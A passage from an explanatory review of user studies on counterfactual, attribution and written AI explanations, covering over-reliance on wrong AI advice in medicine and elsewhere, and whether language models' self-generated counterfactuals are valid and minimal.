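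People shown redrawn images predicted the classifier's answers far better than either heat-map group. Both differences were about one and a half times the typical spread of scores, much larger than the effects in the drink-driving experiments. They were also more satisfied with their explanations. Compared with the LRP group, they trusted the classifier more and were less angry and more relaxed, but they didn't reliably differ from the LIME group on these three ratings.

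The task may have been much easier with the redrawn images. Participants could use the slider while they made their predictions, and it always changed the image away from the classifier's answer. If the lungs cleared up, the answer must have been pneumonia, and if they clouded over, it must have been healthy. Anyone who noticed this could predict nearly every answer without understanding how the classifier works. The heat maps gave no such clue, because the classifier used much the same parts of the lungs for both answers.

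What participants wrote afterwards is better evidence of their understanding. When asked what the classifier relied on, people with redrawn images more often gave the correct answer, the cloudiness of the lungs. People with heat maps often mentioned other parts of the body, such as the abdomen, spine or armpits.

People who saw the redrawn images were also more confident that they could use such explanations to detect pneumonia in future. This is slightly alarming, because the researchers had chosen the X-rays so that the classifier misclassified half of them, and they told participants its answers but not whether those answers were right.

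### A chatbot's diagnosis

Other studies have compared how much lay people trust counterfactuals and other forms of explanation. The largest, *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021), had 750 participants. Mittelstadt was one of the three authors who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017.

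Participants watched a three-minute video of a chatbot that asks about someone's symptoms and then diagnoses either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare disease that also causes head pain. The chatbot explained its diagnosis in one of three ways or gave no explanation. For temporal arteritis, the explanations were as follows:

| Form | What the chatbot told the patient |
|---|---|
| Main symptoms | It thought so because of severe pain at the temples and a painful scalp and jaw |
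| Social proof | It thought so because 8,217 people with these symptoms had received this diagnosis |
| Counterfactual | It would have suggested a migraine if the scalp and jaw hadn't hurt |

For migraine, the form of explanation had no significant effect on trust (p = .65). For temporal arteritis, the effect on trust was also not significant (p = .09), and neither were the effects on faith in the explanation (p = .27) and comprehension (p = .11), which were tested separately. Yet according to the paper's abstract, different explanations lead to "significantly different levels of trust" when people need more information. A safer conclusion is that the study found no reliable difference.

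Trust in the explanations depended more on the disease than on their form. People who read a counterfactual reported better comprehension for migraine than for temporal arteritis. Woodcock and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual's wording may have caused this, but people who received no explanation showed the same pattern, so unfamiliarity with temporal arteritis is probably enough to explain it.

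The participants' comments suggest that a counterfactual in medicine can address the wrong alternative. Of the 195 people who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed something more serious. A refused loan applicant has only one alternative in mind, approval, but a patient may have several. The chatbot's counterfactual ruled out a migraine, when the reader may have been worrying about a stroke. Woodcock and colleagues recommend letting users say which alternative concerns them.

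The participants were healthy people watching someone else's consultation. They had no pain, and nothing depended on whether they believed the diagnosis.

### Poisonous mushrooms

*AI Trust* (de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a browser game in which players decided which of 12 mushrooms to eat, with advice from an AI. The researchers analysed data from 211 of the 215 participants. Each player received feature attributions, counterfactuals or no explanation, and played the game twice, once with an AI that was 96% accurate and once with one that was 60% accurate. After each game, players rated the AI on scales from 0 to 7.

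| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from ratings of eight traits such as "reliable" | 4.98 | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| Trust, from a single question | 4.45 | 4.02 | 3.97 |
| Self-rated understanding of the AI | 4.70 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Followed the accurate AI | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Followed the inaccurate AI | 75% | 81% | 84% |

Attributions raised self-rated understanding and the trust score based on eight traits. Scores on the single trust question followed the same order, but the differences were not significant (p = .10). Counterfactuals did no better than no explanation on any of these measures. That result is a little surprising, because all the mushroom features, such as odour and cap colour, were categorical, and people in the drink-driving experiments found categorical features easiest.

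Players who saw attributions rated even the inaccurate AI as more trustworthy than other players did. De Brito Duarte and colleagues therefore warn that explanations may lead to over-reliance. But the same players followed the inaccurate AI least often, so their behaviour doesn't support the warning. Averaging the two games would have hidden this difference, since all three groups followed the AI about 84% of the time overall.

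### Lamps, blinds and locked doors

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked when people prefer counterfactual explanations to causal ones. They wrote software that explains the behaviour of automated homes and offices. When a lamp unexpectedly comes on, for example, the explanation might be that the lamp would have stayed off if the room had been empty.

The software selects a change partly by criteria that resemble the preferences Byrne describes. It first searches for something the user can control. It then gives priority to changes that are few, recent and unlikely to disturb other devices, and to those that undo unusual events.

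Seventeen people, recruited through personal contacts, viewed six puzzling situations and ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. They had no clear favourite between the two kinds of explanation, ranking causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also last more often. They tended to prefer causal explanations when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system did.

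On a five-point scale, participants rated the language of the causal explanations at 4.24 and that of the counterfactuals at 2.94. They rated the content almost equally, at 3.53 and 3.65. The software builds its sentences from a template, which produced wordings such as "if the plant lights were not off", so participants may have disliked the template's wording more than the counterfactuals themselves.

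The two kinds of explanation also differed in content, as they would in ordinary conversation. In one situation, the causal explanation was that the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room. The counterfactual was that they would have been at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector. A person who wants brighter lights can act on the counterfactual, but it doesn't explain why they are dim. With 17 participants, differences between individual situations could easily be due to chance. It is still plausible that people want a remedy when they have a problem to solve, and this fits the loan study in which people preferred counterfactuals after a refusal.

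### Why the results conflict

LIME produced the attributions in the mushroom game and in one of the X-ray groups. It did better than counterfactuals in the game but much worse on X-rays, so attributions can't be better or worse than counterfactuals in general.

The tasks required different information. A mushroom's features have names, so a player can use the information that odour influenced the recommendation. On an X-ray, the heat map marks the lungs, which anyone would expect a pneumonia classifier to use. People needed to know which signs in the lungs affected the classification, and the altered image showed them. Attributions also suited the ranking task that Brown and colleagues gave clinicians.

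The experiments also differed in whether they included a group without explanations. In the mushroom game, comparison with this group showed that attributions had raised trust and counterfactuals had not. The X-ray experiment had no such group, so part of the difference may have come from heat maps that misled people about where to look. Röber and colleagues included one, and would have reported no significant differences if they had only compared explanations with each other.

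Measuring ratings and measuring behaviour could lead to different conclusions about the same people. The Alien Zoo players rated two forms of explanation equally but learned more from one. Among the mushroom players, those given attributions reported the most trust in the inaccurate AI but followed it the least. The symptom-checker and smart-home studies collected only ratings and preferences, so we can't tell from them whether participants would have behaved differently with another form of explanation.

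It also seems to matter whether people can still see the explanation when they answer. In the house-price experiment, intervals helped while they were on the screen, but people who had to predict the AI's output without them did no better than anyone else. The X-ray experiment found a large effect in a task where the altered image was always available. The drink-driving experiments removed the explanations before the test, and the differences between them were small. A loan officer can usually consult an explanation while she decides, but an applicant who tries to advise her brother has to rely on memory.

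## Who follows wrong AI advice, and do explanations help people reject it?

An explanation that only makes a loan officer more willing to accept an AI's advice doesn't help her tell good advice from bad, but it can still improve her accuracy if the AI is usually right.

### Why more agreement is not better judgement

Suppose she decides 100 yes-or-no cases. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one. Without explanations, she follows the software 75% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. With explanations, these figures rise to 90% and 65%.

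If the software is right in 80 of the cases, she makes 60 + 10 = 70 correct decisions without explanations and 72 + 7 = 79 with them. If it is right in only 50, she makes 37.5 + 25 = 62.5 without them and 45 + 17.5 = 62.5 with them. The explanations make her agree more often, but she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. She still follows right advice 25 percentage points more often than wrong advice.

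In general,

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

where p is the share of advice that is right, r is how often she follows right advice, and w is how often she follows wrong advice. If an explanation raises r and w by the same amount d, accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1). This is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time, and a loss whenever it is right less than half the time.

The table adds an invented explanation that does improve her judgement.

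| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 50% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 65% | 79% | 62.5% |
| Discriminating explanation | 80% | 35% | 77% | 72.5% |

An experimenter who tested only the better AI would pick the persuasive explanation. The house-price experiment has the same problem, because people who saw interval counterfactuals may simply have stayed closer to the AI's figure. To judge an explanation, we need to measure separately how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

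### Therapists, students and wrong scores

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew examined who follows wrong AI advice and whether counterfactual explanations help people reject it. Seven therapists, with an average of almost 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no such experience watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They rated how far the patient could move and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for instance by leaning the trunk. They first rated each video without the AI, then saw a neural network's score with an explanation, and gave a final rating.

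Everyone used two versions of the system, in random order. One explained the score with a chart of the three most important features, comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other added counterfactuals in words to the same chart, such as how much smaller the shoulder and elbow movements would have had to be for the score to fall from full to limited range. Each person made eight decisions with each version. The researchers chose the cases so that the network was right in three and wrong in five.

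Because the advice was wrong so often, people mostly did worse after seeing it than alone. Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1-score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and runs here from 0 to 100. After wrong advice, therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals. Lay people's scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively. Right advice tended to improve performance, most clearly for lay people with the chart (p < .05) and less certainly for therapists with counterfactuals (p < .1).

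The researchers also counted final decisions. The table shows the difference between the versions with and without counterfactuals. The totals follow from the five wrong and three right scores each person saw.

| With counterfactuals added | Therapists | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 11 more times out of 35 | 28 more times out of 50 |
| Rejected right advice | 6 more times out of 21 | 4 more times out of 30 |
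| Decided correctly overall | 5 more times out of 56 | 24 more times out of 80 |

Across both groups, this comes to 29 more correct decisions out of 136, which is the 21% reduction in over-reliance that Lee and Chew report. The therapists' rejection rate rose by 31 percentage points for wrong advice and 29 for right advice. On these figures, the counterfactuals made them warier of all advice, which helped because most of it was wrong. The lay people did distinguish between wrong and right advice, as their rejection rate rose by 56 points for wrong advice and 13 for right advice.

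If the same increases held with a network that was right in 80 of 100 cases, therapists would reject about 6 more of the 20 wrong scores but 23 more of the 80 right ones, making 17 more mistakes overall. Lay people would reject about 11 more of each, so their total number of mistakes would stay about the same. This projection depends on very small counts, and people might react differently to a better AI. Still, it shows that the finding depends heavily on the system having been wrong five times out of eight.

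The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. When the advice was wrong, lay people's final decisions were correct 56 points more often with counterfactuals, but the drop from their own first ratings was only 4 points smaller. The comparison is rough because an F1-score is not a percentage of correct answers, but it suggests that much of the difference existed before anyone saw the network's score, perhaps because the videos in one version were easier to rate.

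### What the extra effort bought

Participants took longer to decide when they saw counterfactuals. Therapists spent 70 seconds on a decision with them and 49 without, while lay people spent 80 seconds with them and 63 without. Participants also found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating and less useful, and one therapist said that the text could be confusing. Still, eight participants preferred that version overall, eight preferred the one without counterfactuals, and one was neutral.

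Self-reported trust was 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew suggest that the lower figure shows better calibrated trust, because the network was right in only 37.5% of the cases. But participants rated how far they could trust the scores and analysis, not how often they thought the network was right. People may also trust a system less because they find it confusing. The network did much better in ordinary testing, with average F1-scores of 93 for range of movement and 79 for compensation, so a clinician who carried this distrust into daily work would probably be too sceptical.

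The chart also made participants agree more with each other, even when the network was wrong, because they moved towards the same wrong answer. Adding counterfactuals made them agree less. A hospital that treated agreement between staff as a sign of quality would have chosen the version without counterfactuals, which misled participants more.

A study of seventeen people can show that an effect is worth a larger test, but it can't establish the effect's size. The size is especially uncertain for therapists, whose gain of five correct decisions could well be due to chance. Each person saw only five wrong scores per version, so one video with an obvious mistake could change the result noticeably.

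Nobody in the study saw the network's score without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the chart itself increased over-reliance. Nobody saw the chart with other text of the same length, either. Lee and Chew attribute the benefit to more analytical thinking, which the counterfactuals may have prompted, but any addition that kept people looking for another 18 seconds might have done the same.

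### Explanations written by a language model

Larger studies have tested other explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each participant judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them.

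Everyone saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. One group saw only these, while the others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation, none of which was a counterfactual. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the written explanations for diagnoses made by a separate network, whether those diagnoses were right or wrong.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
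|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Answer and heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Answer and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as with the persuasive explanation in the loan officer's case. Written explanations still had the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right ten times out of twelve.

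Compared with the answer alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. Explanations therefore help on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people would respond to a worse AI in the same way. The average also doesn't show what kinds of errors people make, and in this task some would be melanomas mistaken for harmless moles.

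The extra harm from written explanations was only just statistically significant (p = .035). After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated it at 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

GPT-4V rarely described signs that weren't in the picture. More often, it applied a real criterion to a doubtful case. The network classified one irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves did not match. Doctors do treat asymmetry as a warning sign, so a lay reader had little reason to object.

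When the AI was right, lay people benefited even from written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor, so they were evidently not judging the reasons very closely. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which gives the same accuracy figures for the published version, written explanations often made people more confident in wrong answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. Explanations that expressed more doubt might have misled people less.

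### Did the physicians resist?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they looked at photographs of various skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses. On their own, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. With AI advice, this rose by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the AI's answer alone (25.8 points) and smallest with written explanations (17.7 points), though the difference could be due to chance (p = .27).

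The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, and Xu and colleagues call them resilient. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports the lead researcher's view that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

This may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. Suppose a physician sees 100 photographs for which the AI is wrong, and copies its diagnosis in 40 of them, chosen at random. She loses about five correct answers. In the other 35 she replaces one wrong diagnosis with another, which doesn't change her score. Lay people, who were right about 70% of the time on their own, could lose much more. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's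 wrong diagnosis.

The researchers made a fairer comparison by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if their answers were right only when the AI was right. More students than physicians were deferential, by 6.7 percentage points (p = .037). This supports the idea that expertise helps protect people from wrong advice, but the difference is modest and the measure has a similar flaw. A student who didn't know the conditions the AI got wrong would count as deferential even if she had ignored its advice and guessed wrong.

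Written explanations gave the physicians a better idea of which diagnoses to doubt. Without AI advice, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49. This could be valuable in a clinic, because a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order a test or ask a colleague.

The physicians' resistance also depended on when the advice came. Half the participants decided before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer first. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the advice came first. After everyone had gone through the photographs a second time, the order made no difference to final accuracy in either group. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

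*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, gives a more careful summary than "resilient", saying that the effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely". Other researchers did find that physicians were misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both higher accuracy and false reliance, as one would expect from persuasive advice that is usually right.

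### Knowing the field and knowing AI

A person may know about skin disease, about AI, about both or about neither. Studies that compare doctors with the public usually vary only knowledge of skin disease, but readers can easily attribute the result to differences in general sophistication.

In Lee and Chew's study, the students rated their experience with recent technology at 5.2 out of 7 on average, and the therapists rated theirs at 3.9. Yet wrong advice reduced the students' accuracy more. Knowing what a stroke survivor's arm should look like apparently protected people better than being at ease with technology. However, the scale asked about laptops, activity trackers and voice assistants, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether people knew how a neural network can fail.

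Among the physicians and medical students in Xu and colleagues' study, those with more expertise in skin disease deferred to the AI less often (p = .005), separately from any effect of being a qualified doctor.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) looked at AI experience among 283 people with no special expertise in the task. Participants saw the grades, background and finances of 15 Portuguese university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They made each prediction before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the students. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw feature attributions as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

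People with AI experience did not study the explanations for longer. The best estimate is that they took 2% more time, with a 95% range from 20% less to 30% more. How much people thought they knew about student support didn't affect the time either, but the format did. People took about four times as long when the suggestion came with text as when it came with no explanation, perhaps just because they needed the time to read it.

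Many participants didn't read the AI's explanation. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that case missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation combined.

Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the test too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. In general, people took only about half as long when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the person and the AI share.

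Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. They could have scored 73.3% by copying the AI every time.

### Do experts doubt too much and novices too little?

Researchers often say that experts under-rely on advice and novices over-rely on it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled. In another, professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm than lay people did, and lost accuracy as a result. The eight judges who barely used their risk scores would also fit this pattern.

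Xu and colleagues' physicians seem to fit this pattern too. With the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, but they would have reached about 79% by copying its suggestion. The right diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third. The researchers praised the physicians for resisting bad advice, but the physicians also resisted much of the good advice.

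The results for lay people fit the claim less easily. They readily followed wrong advice, but they also rejected enough correct advice that their final accuracy was 75.8%, below the 83.3% they would have got by copying the AI.

Doctors also accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), medical doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients with advice from a simulated AI, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Their training stayed the same throughout, but the AI's performance on recent patients, or their feelings about it, changed.

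Wolczynski and colleagues measured expertise by how expert people considered themselves, because earlier research suggests that this confidence, more than skill, makes people resist advice. In their experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions. An AI either advised them on every decision or told them beforehand that it would sometimes give no advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice it gave when it didn't always advise, while the others tended to accept less.

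The researchers explain this by saying that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own opinion, and become more receptive if they have to do it less often. The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could only be good, and we can't tell whether the confident participants would also have become more willing to accept bad advice.

The claim about experts and novices is probably right as a rough average, but it is a poor guide to any particular person and can mislead a developer who designs one system to reassure doctors and another to caution patients. Lay people can also disagree with an AI when they know the subject, as participants did with the drink-driving app whose decisions the experimenters had reversed. Among the therapists, who supposedly needed persuading to accept AI advice, counterfactuals increased rejection of right advice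 nearly as much as rejection of wrong advice.

### Arguing against the advice

If people accept wrong advice mainly when they trust the AI a great deal, a system could challenge them only at those moments. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this idea on the doctors, and on lay people with university degrees who answered school science questions.

Whenever a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10, the AI's next answer came with a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why that answer might be wrong. The AI might diagnose bronchitis, then mention a symptom that suggested a different illness. Unlike a counterfactual, a counter-explanation describes the real patient, so a doctor can't mistake an imaginary record for a real one, as the judges did.

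The analysis covered cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%, depending on the task and the AI, and improved final accuracy by 8 to 20%. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell, so participants had not simply become more suspicious.

Showing counter-explanations every time worked less well. With an AI that overstated its confidence, people who always saw them did worse when trust was high than people who never saw them. Perhaps they stopped paying attention to the counter-explanations because one came with every answer.

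The comparison at moments of high trust has a weakness, because counter-explanations may themselves change people's trust and therefore which moments count as high-trust. Those moments may not be comparable between groups, even though the groups were random at the start. Across all cases where the person and the AI disagreed, the benefit was smaller but still present in almost every setting.

Conversely, when trust was below 5, a short argument in favour of the AI's answer made people less likely to reject correct advice. Participants who received supporting arguments when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high made the best decisions.

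In a further experiment, the researchers made lay participants wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide, when their trust was high. This pause also reduced over-reliance, even though it added no information, which makes it more likely that some of the benefit in Lee and Chew's study came from the extra time. When trust was low, showing participants a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

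A working system would need to detect when trust is high. These participants reported their trust after every case, which few doctors would put up with. The researchers tried to infer trust from behavior but couldn't do so accurately enough. They also told participants the right answer each time, so that trust could rise and fall with the AI's performance. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct. Their trust may then depend on other things, such as how well the AI writes.

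### Letting people check the evidence

A system can also let people see the material behind its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people who used an AI to check claims. Greta Warren, the lead researcher, also ran the first drink-driving experiment.

Participants saw a claim, the AI's verdict of true or false, and its level of certainty. They could click to open the two documents the AI had relied on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, with only 31% certainty. One of the documents showed that somebody had cut a quotation short, and that the original went on to say a well-placed windmill could repay its energy in three years or less. Anyone who read this could tell,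 without knowing anything about the AI, that the verdict was right.

One group also received a written explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third received no explanation. The AI's verdicts were correct for half of the eight claims.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
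| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The first two rows differ by 37 to 39 points in every group. Neither explanation made people reliably more or less inclined to use the AI's verdict, and neither helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. However, people liked having the explanations and rated them more helpful than no explanation.

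People who saw no explanation opened the documents more often than people who saw one, some of whom seem to have used it as a summary. This did no visible harm here, but it could if an explanation misrepresented a document that people then didn't open. People who trusted the AI more also relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence, so those most at risk of following a wrong verdict were the least likely to check it.

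All but three of the 208 participants opened some of the evidence. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to sources only 22 to 28% of the time. Participants here may have looked more often because the documents opened on the same screen with one click, or because people in a paid experiment had little else to do. They had up to five minutes for each claim.

Every group could open the documents, so without a comparison group that had no evidence, the experiment can't show that evidence was what helped people avoid wrong verdicts. Choosing "do more research" was also easy because it had no penalty. If a loan officer sent every doubtful case for further research, her manager would soon object.

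Evidence also has limits. The researchers removed the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. An AI that chose documents full of numbers could therefore persuade people for a bad reason, much as GPT-4V did by mentioning asymmetry.

Still, people need facts about the claim, the patient or the applicant to find out that advice is wrong, and evidence can supply those facts more easily than a counterfactual can. The two might also work well together, though none of these experiments gave people both. Suppose a loan officer reads "we would have approved the loan at an income of £31,000" and can open the applicant's payslips. She would know to check the payslips first, because a small error in the recorded income would have been enough to change the recommendation.

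## Can people rely on a chatbot's account of what would change its answer?

A loan officer who reads "we would have approved the loan at an income of £31,000" and then checks the payslips is assuming that £31,000 is the right figure. The figure is probably right if it came from a search like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, because the search has already run the lender's model on the changed application.

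A lender might instead use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, both to assess applications and to explain the results. When someone asks the model what would have changed its answer, it generates a reply as it does any other text, by producing likely text a piece at a time. This process doesn't require the model to assess the changed application. The reply may look exactly like a searched counterfactual, and may be true, but nobody has checked it. Researchers call this kind of reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

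### Checking the claim

In this check, the model first decides a case. The researchers then ask it to change the case so that it would have given the other answer. Finally, they give it the changed case in a new conversation and see whether it gives that answer. The new conversation matters because the model's earlier answer might otherwise influence the new one.

A self-generated counterfactual is valid if the answer flips. It is minimal if no smaller change would have flipped it.

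Suppose a chatbot refuses the applicant who earns £30,000 and wants £20,000. We ask it about other loan sizes at the same income and find that it approves anything up to £17,000, so £17,000 is the only counterfactual that is both valid and minimal. If the chatbot tells her that it would have approved £5,000, the counterfactual is valid but far from minimal, and she may borrow £12,000 less than she could have. An answer of £19,000 would be a smaller change, but it is invalid, and the chatbot will refuse her again if she applies for that amount.

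Validity alone is easy to achieve, because a chatbot can always suggest a tiny loan.

### Too far or not far enough

To know whether a change is the smallest possible, researchers need to know how the model would answer every nearby case. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, arranged this by keeping the cases simple. Seven language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, did three yes-or-no tasks:

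- whether a person earns over $50,000, from age and education
- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, and the researchers collected every model's answer to all of them. They could then measure how far a valid counterfactual overshot the decision boundary:

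overshoot = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original case, x′ is the model's counterfactual, and x* is the nearest case that really flips the answer. An overshoot of 100% would be the full distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other.

The researchers asked for counterfactuals in two ways. One request was simply for a change that would flip the answer, and the other was for the smallest such change. These are the results for o3, which OpenAI had built to reason at length before answering:

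| Task | Average overshoot, any change | Found the smallest change | Average overshoot, smallest change requested | Found the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 4.3% | 2% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 42% | 0% | 1% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 0% | 2% | 17.5% |

When o3 could change the input by any amount, all of its counterfactuals were valid, but they were often useless. When asked to edit a house's details so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. A seller learns nothing from that answer about the point at which the model's estimate passes $1.5 million.

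When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the overshoot nearly disappeared, but only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were still valid. The rest were too small to cross the boundary. The results were similar for the other models. On the income task, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

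An invalid counterfactual is the more harmful of the two failures. The applicant who is told £5,000 borrows less than she could have, but she still gets a loan.

### Why the models miss

For at least one model, Llama 3.3 70B, most invalid counterfactuals do not seem to result from inconsistent answers, which would leave no fixed boundary to find. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times, the model's answers varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91% of its invalid counterfactuals were invalid under all 50 wordings.

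Poor arithmetic also explains little of the models' difficulty in saying what would change their answers. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the models trained to reason at length chose correctly at least 98% of the time, compared with 58 to 72% for the others. Yet their explanations were no better.

The models do not seem to try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, wrote before it replied. In these texts, the model compared distances correctly, but it treated the decision as an outside system's and never addressed what it would answer itself. Explicit instructions to predict its own answer raised its share of valid counterfactuals only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

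The researchers suggest that training does not encourage this skill, because it rewards knowledge of the world but never rewards correctly predicting what the model would answer in another conversation. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and 30 texts from one model are weak evidence about the other six.

### Reviews, sentences and patients

Ordinary text is harder to study than a table of houses, since nobody can list every possible film review and find the nearest one that flips the answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge whether film reviews were positive and how pairs of sentences were logically related, then edit the text to try to flip their own answers. They measured how often the answer flipped and how much of the original text was kept.

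Larger models succeeded more often, with the share of edits that flipped the answer rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The models ranged from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters (numerical weights), or roughly six doublings, so the trend can't continue much further before the share reaches 100%.

The researchers also asked each model to name the key evidence for its answer before editing the text. The resulting edits flipped the answer no more reliably than those made without this step, and on the whole less often. A person comparing the two sets would probably still have preferred them, because they changed less of the text and fell more often on words that human readers had marked as important.

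Clinical questions were harder still. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models produced 900 counterfactuals, of which only 228 (25%) were valid. For MedGemma, a model built for medicine, between 62% and 68% were valid, depending on the difficulty of the questions, which implies an average of about 17% for the other five. In over half of the failures, the changed case still led to the same answer. However, the standard was stricter than in the 2025 study, because it also ruled out changes that were too dramatic, which accounted for a quarter of the failures.

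Neither study repeats the 2025 test, in which the nearest counterfactual was known. Newer models have since replaced all seven tested in 2025, and the ten that Kalyvas and colleagues used come from older families. In the 2025 test, a model's general ability had no clear relation to its success, so although the strongest models of 2026 may do better, I wouldn't assume so without a new test.

### Predicting the next answer

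Most people who question a chatbot want to know roughly how it will treat similar cases, and don't need to know exactly where its answer would change. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test of whether explanations in ordinary language help with this, called counterfactual simulatability. People read the chatbot's explanation, then predict how it would answer related questions. "Counterfactual" refers to these questions, and the explanation can give any kind of reason.

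If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also answer "yes" for penguins. The researchers then put the penguin question to the model. The explanation's precision is

precision = inferences that match the model's answers ÷ all inferences

Questions that the explanation doesn't settle are left out. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions it does settle are more varied.

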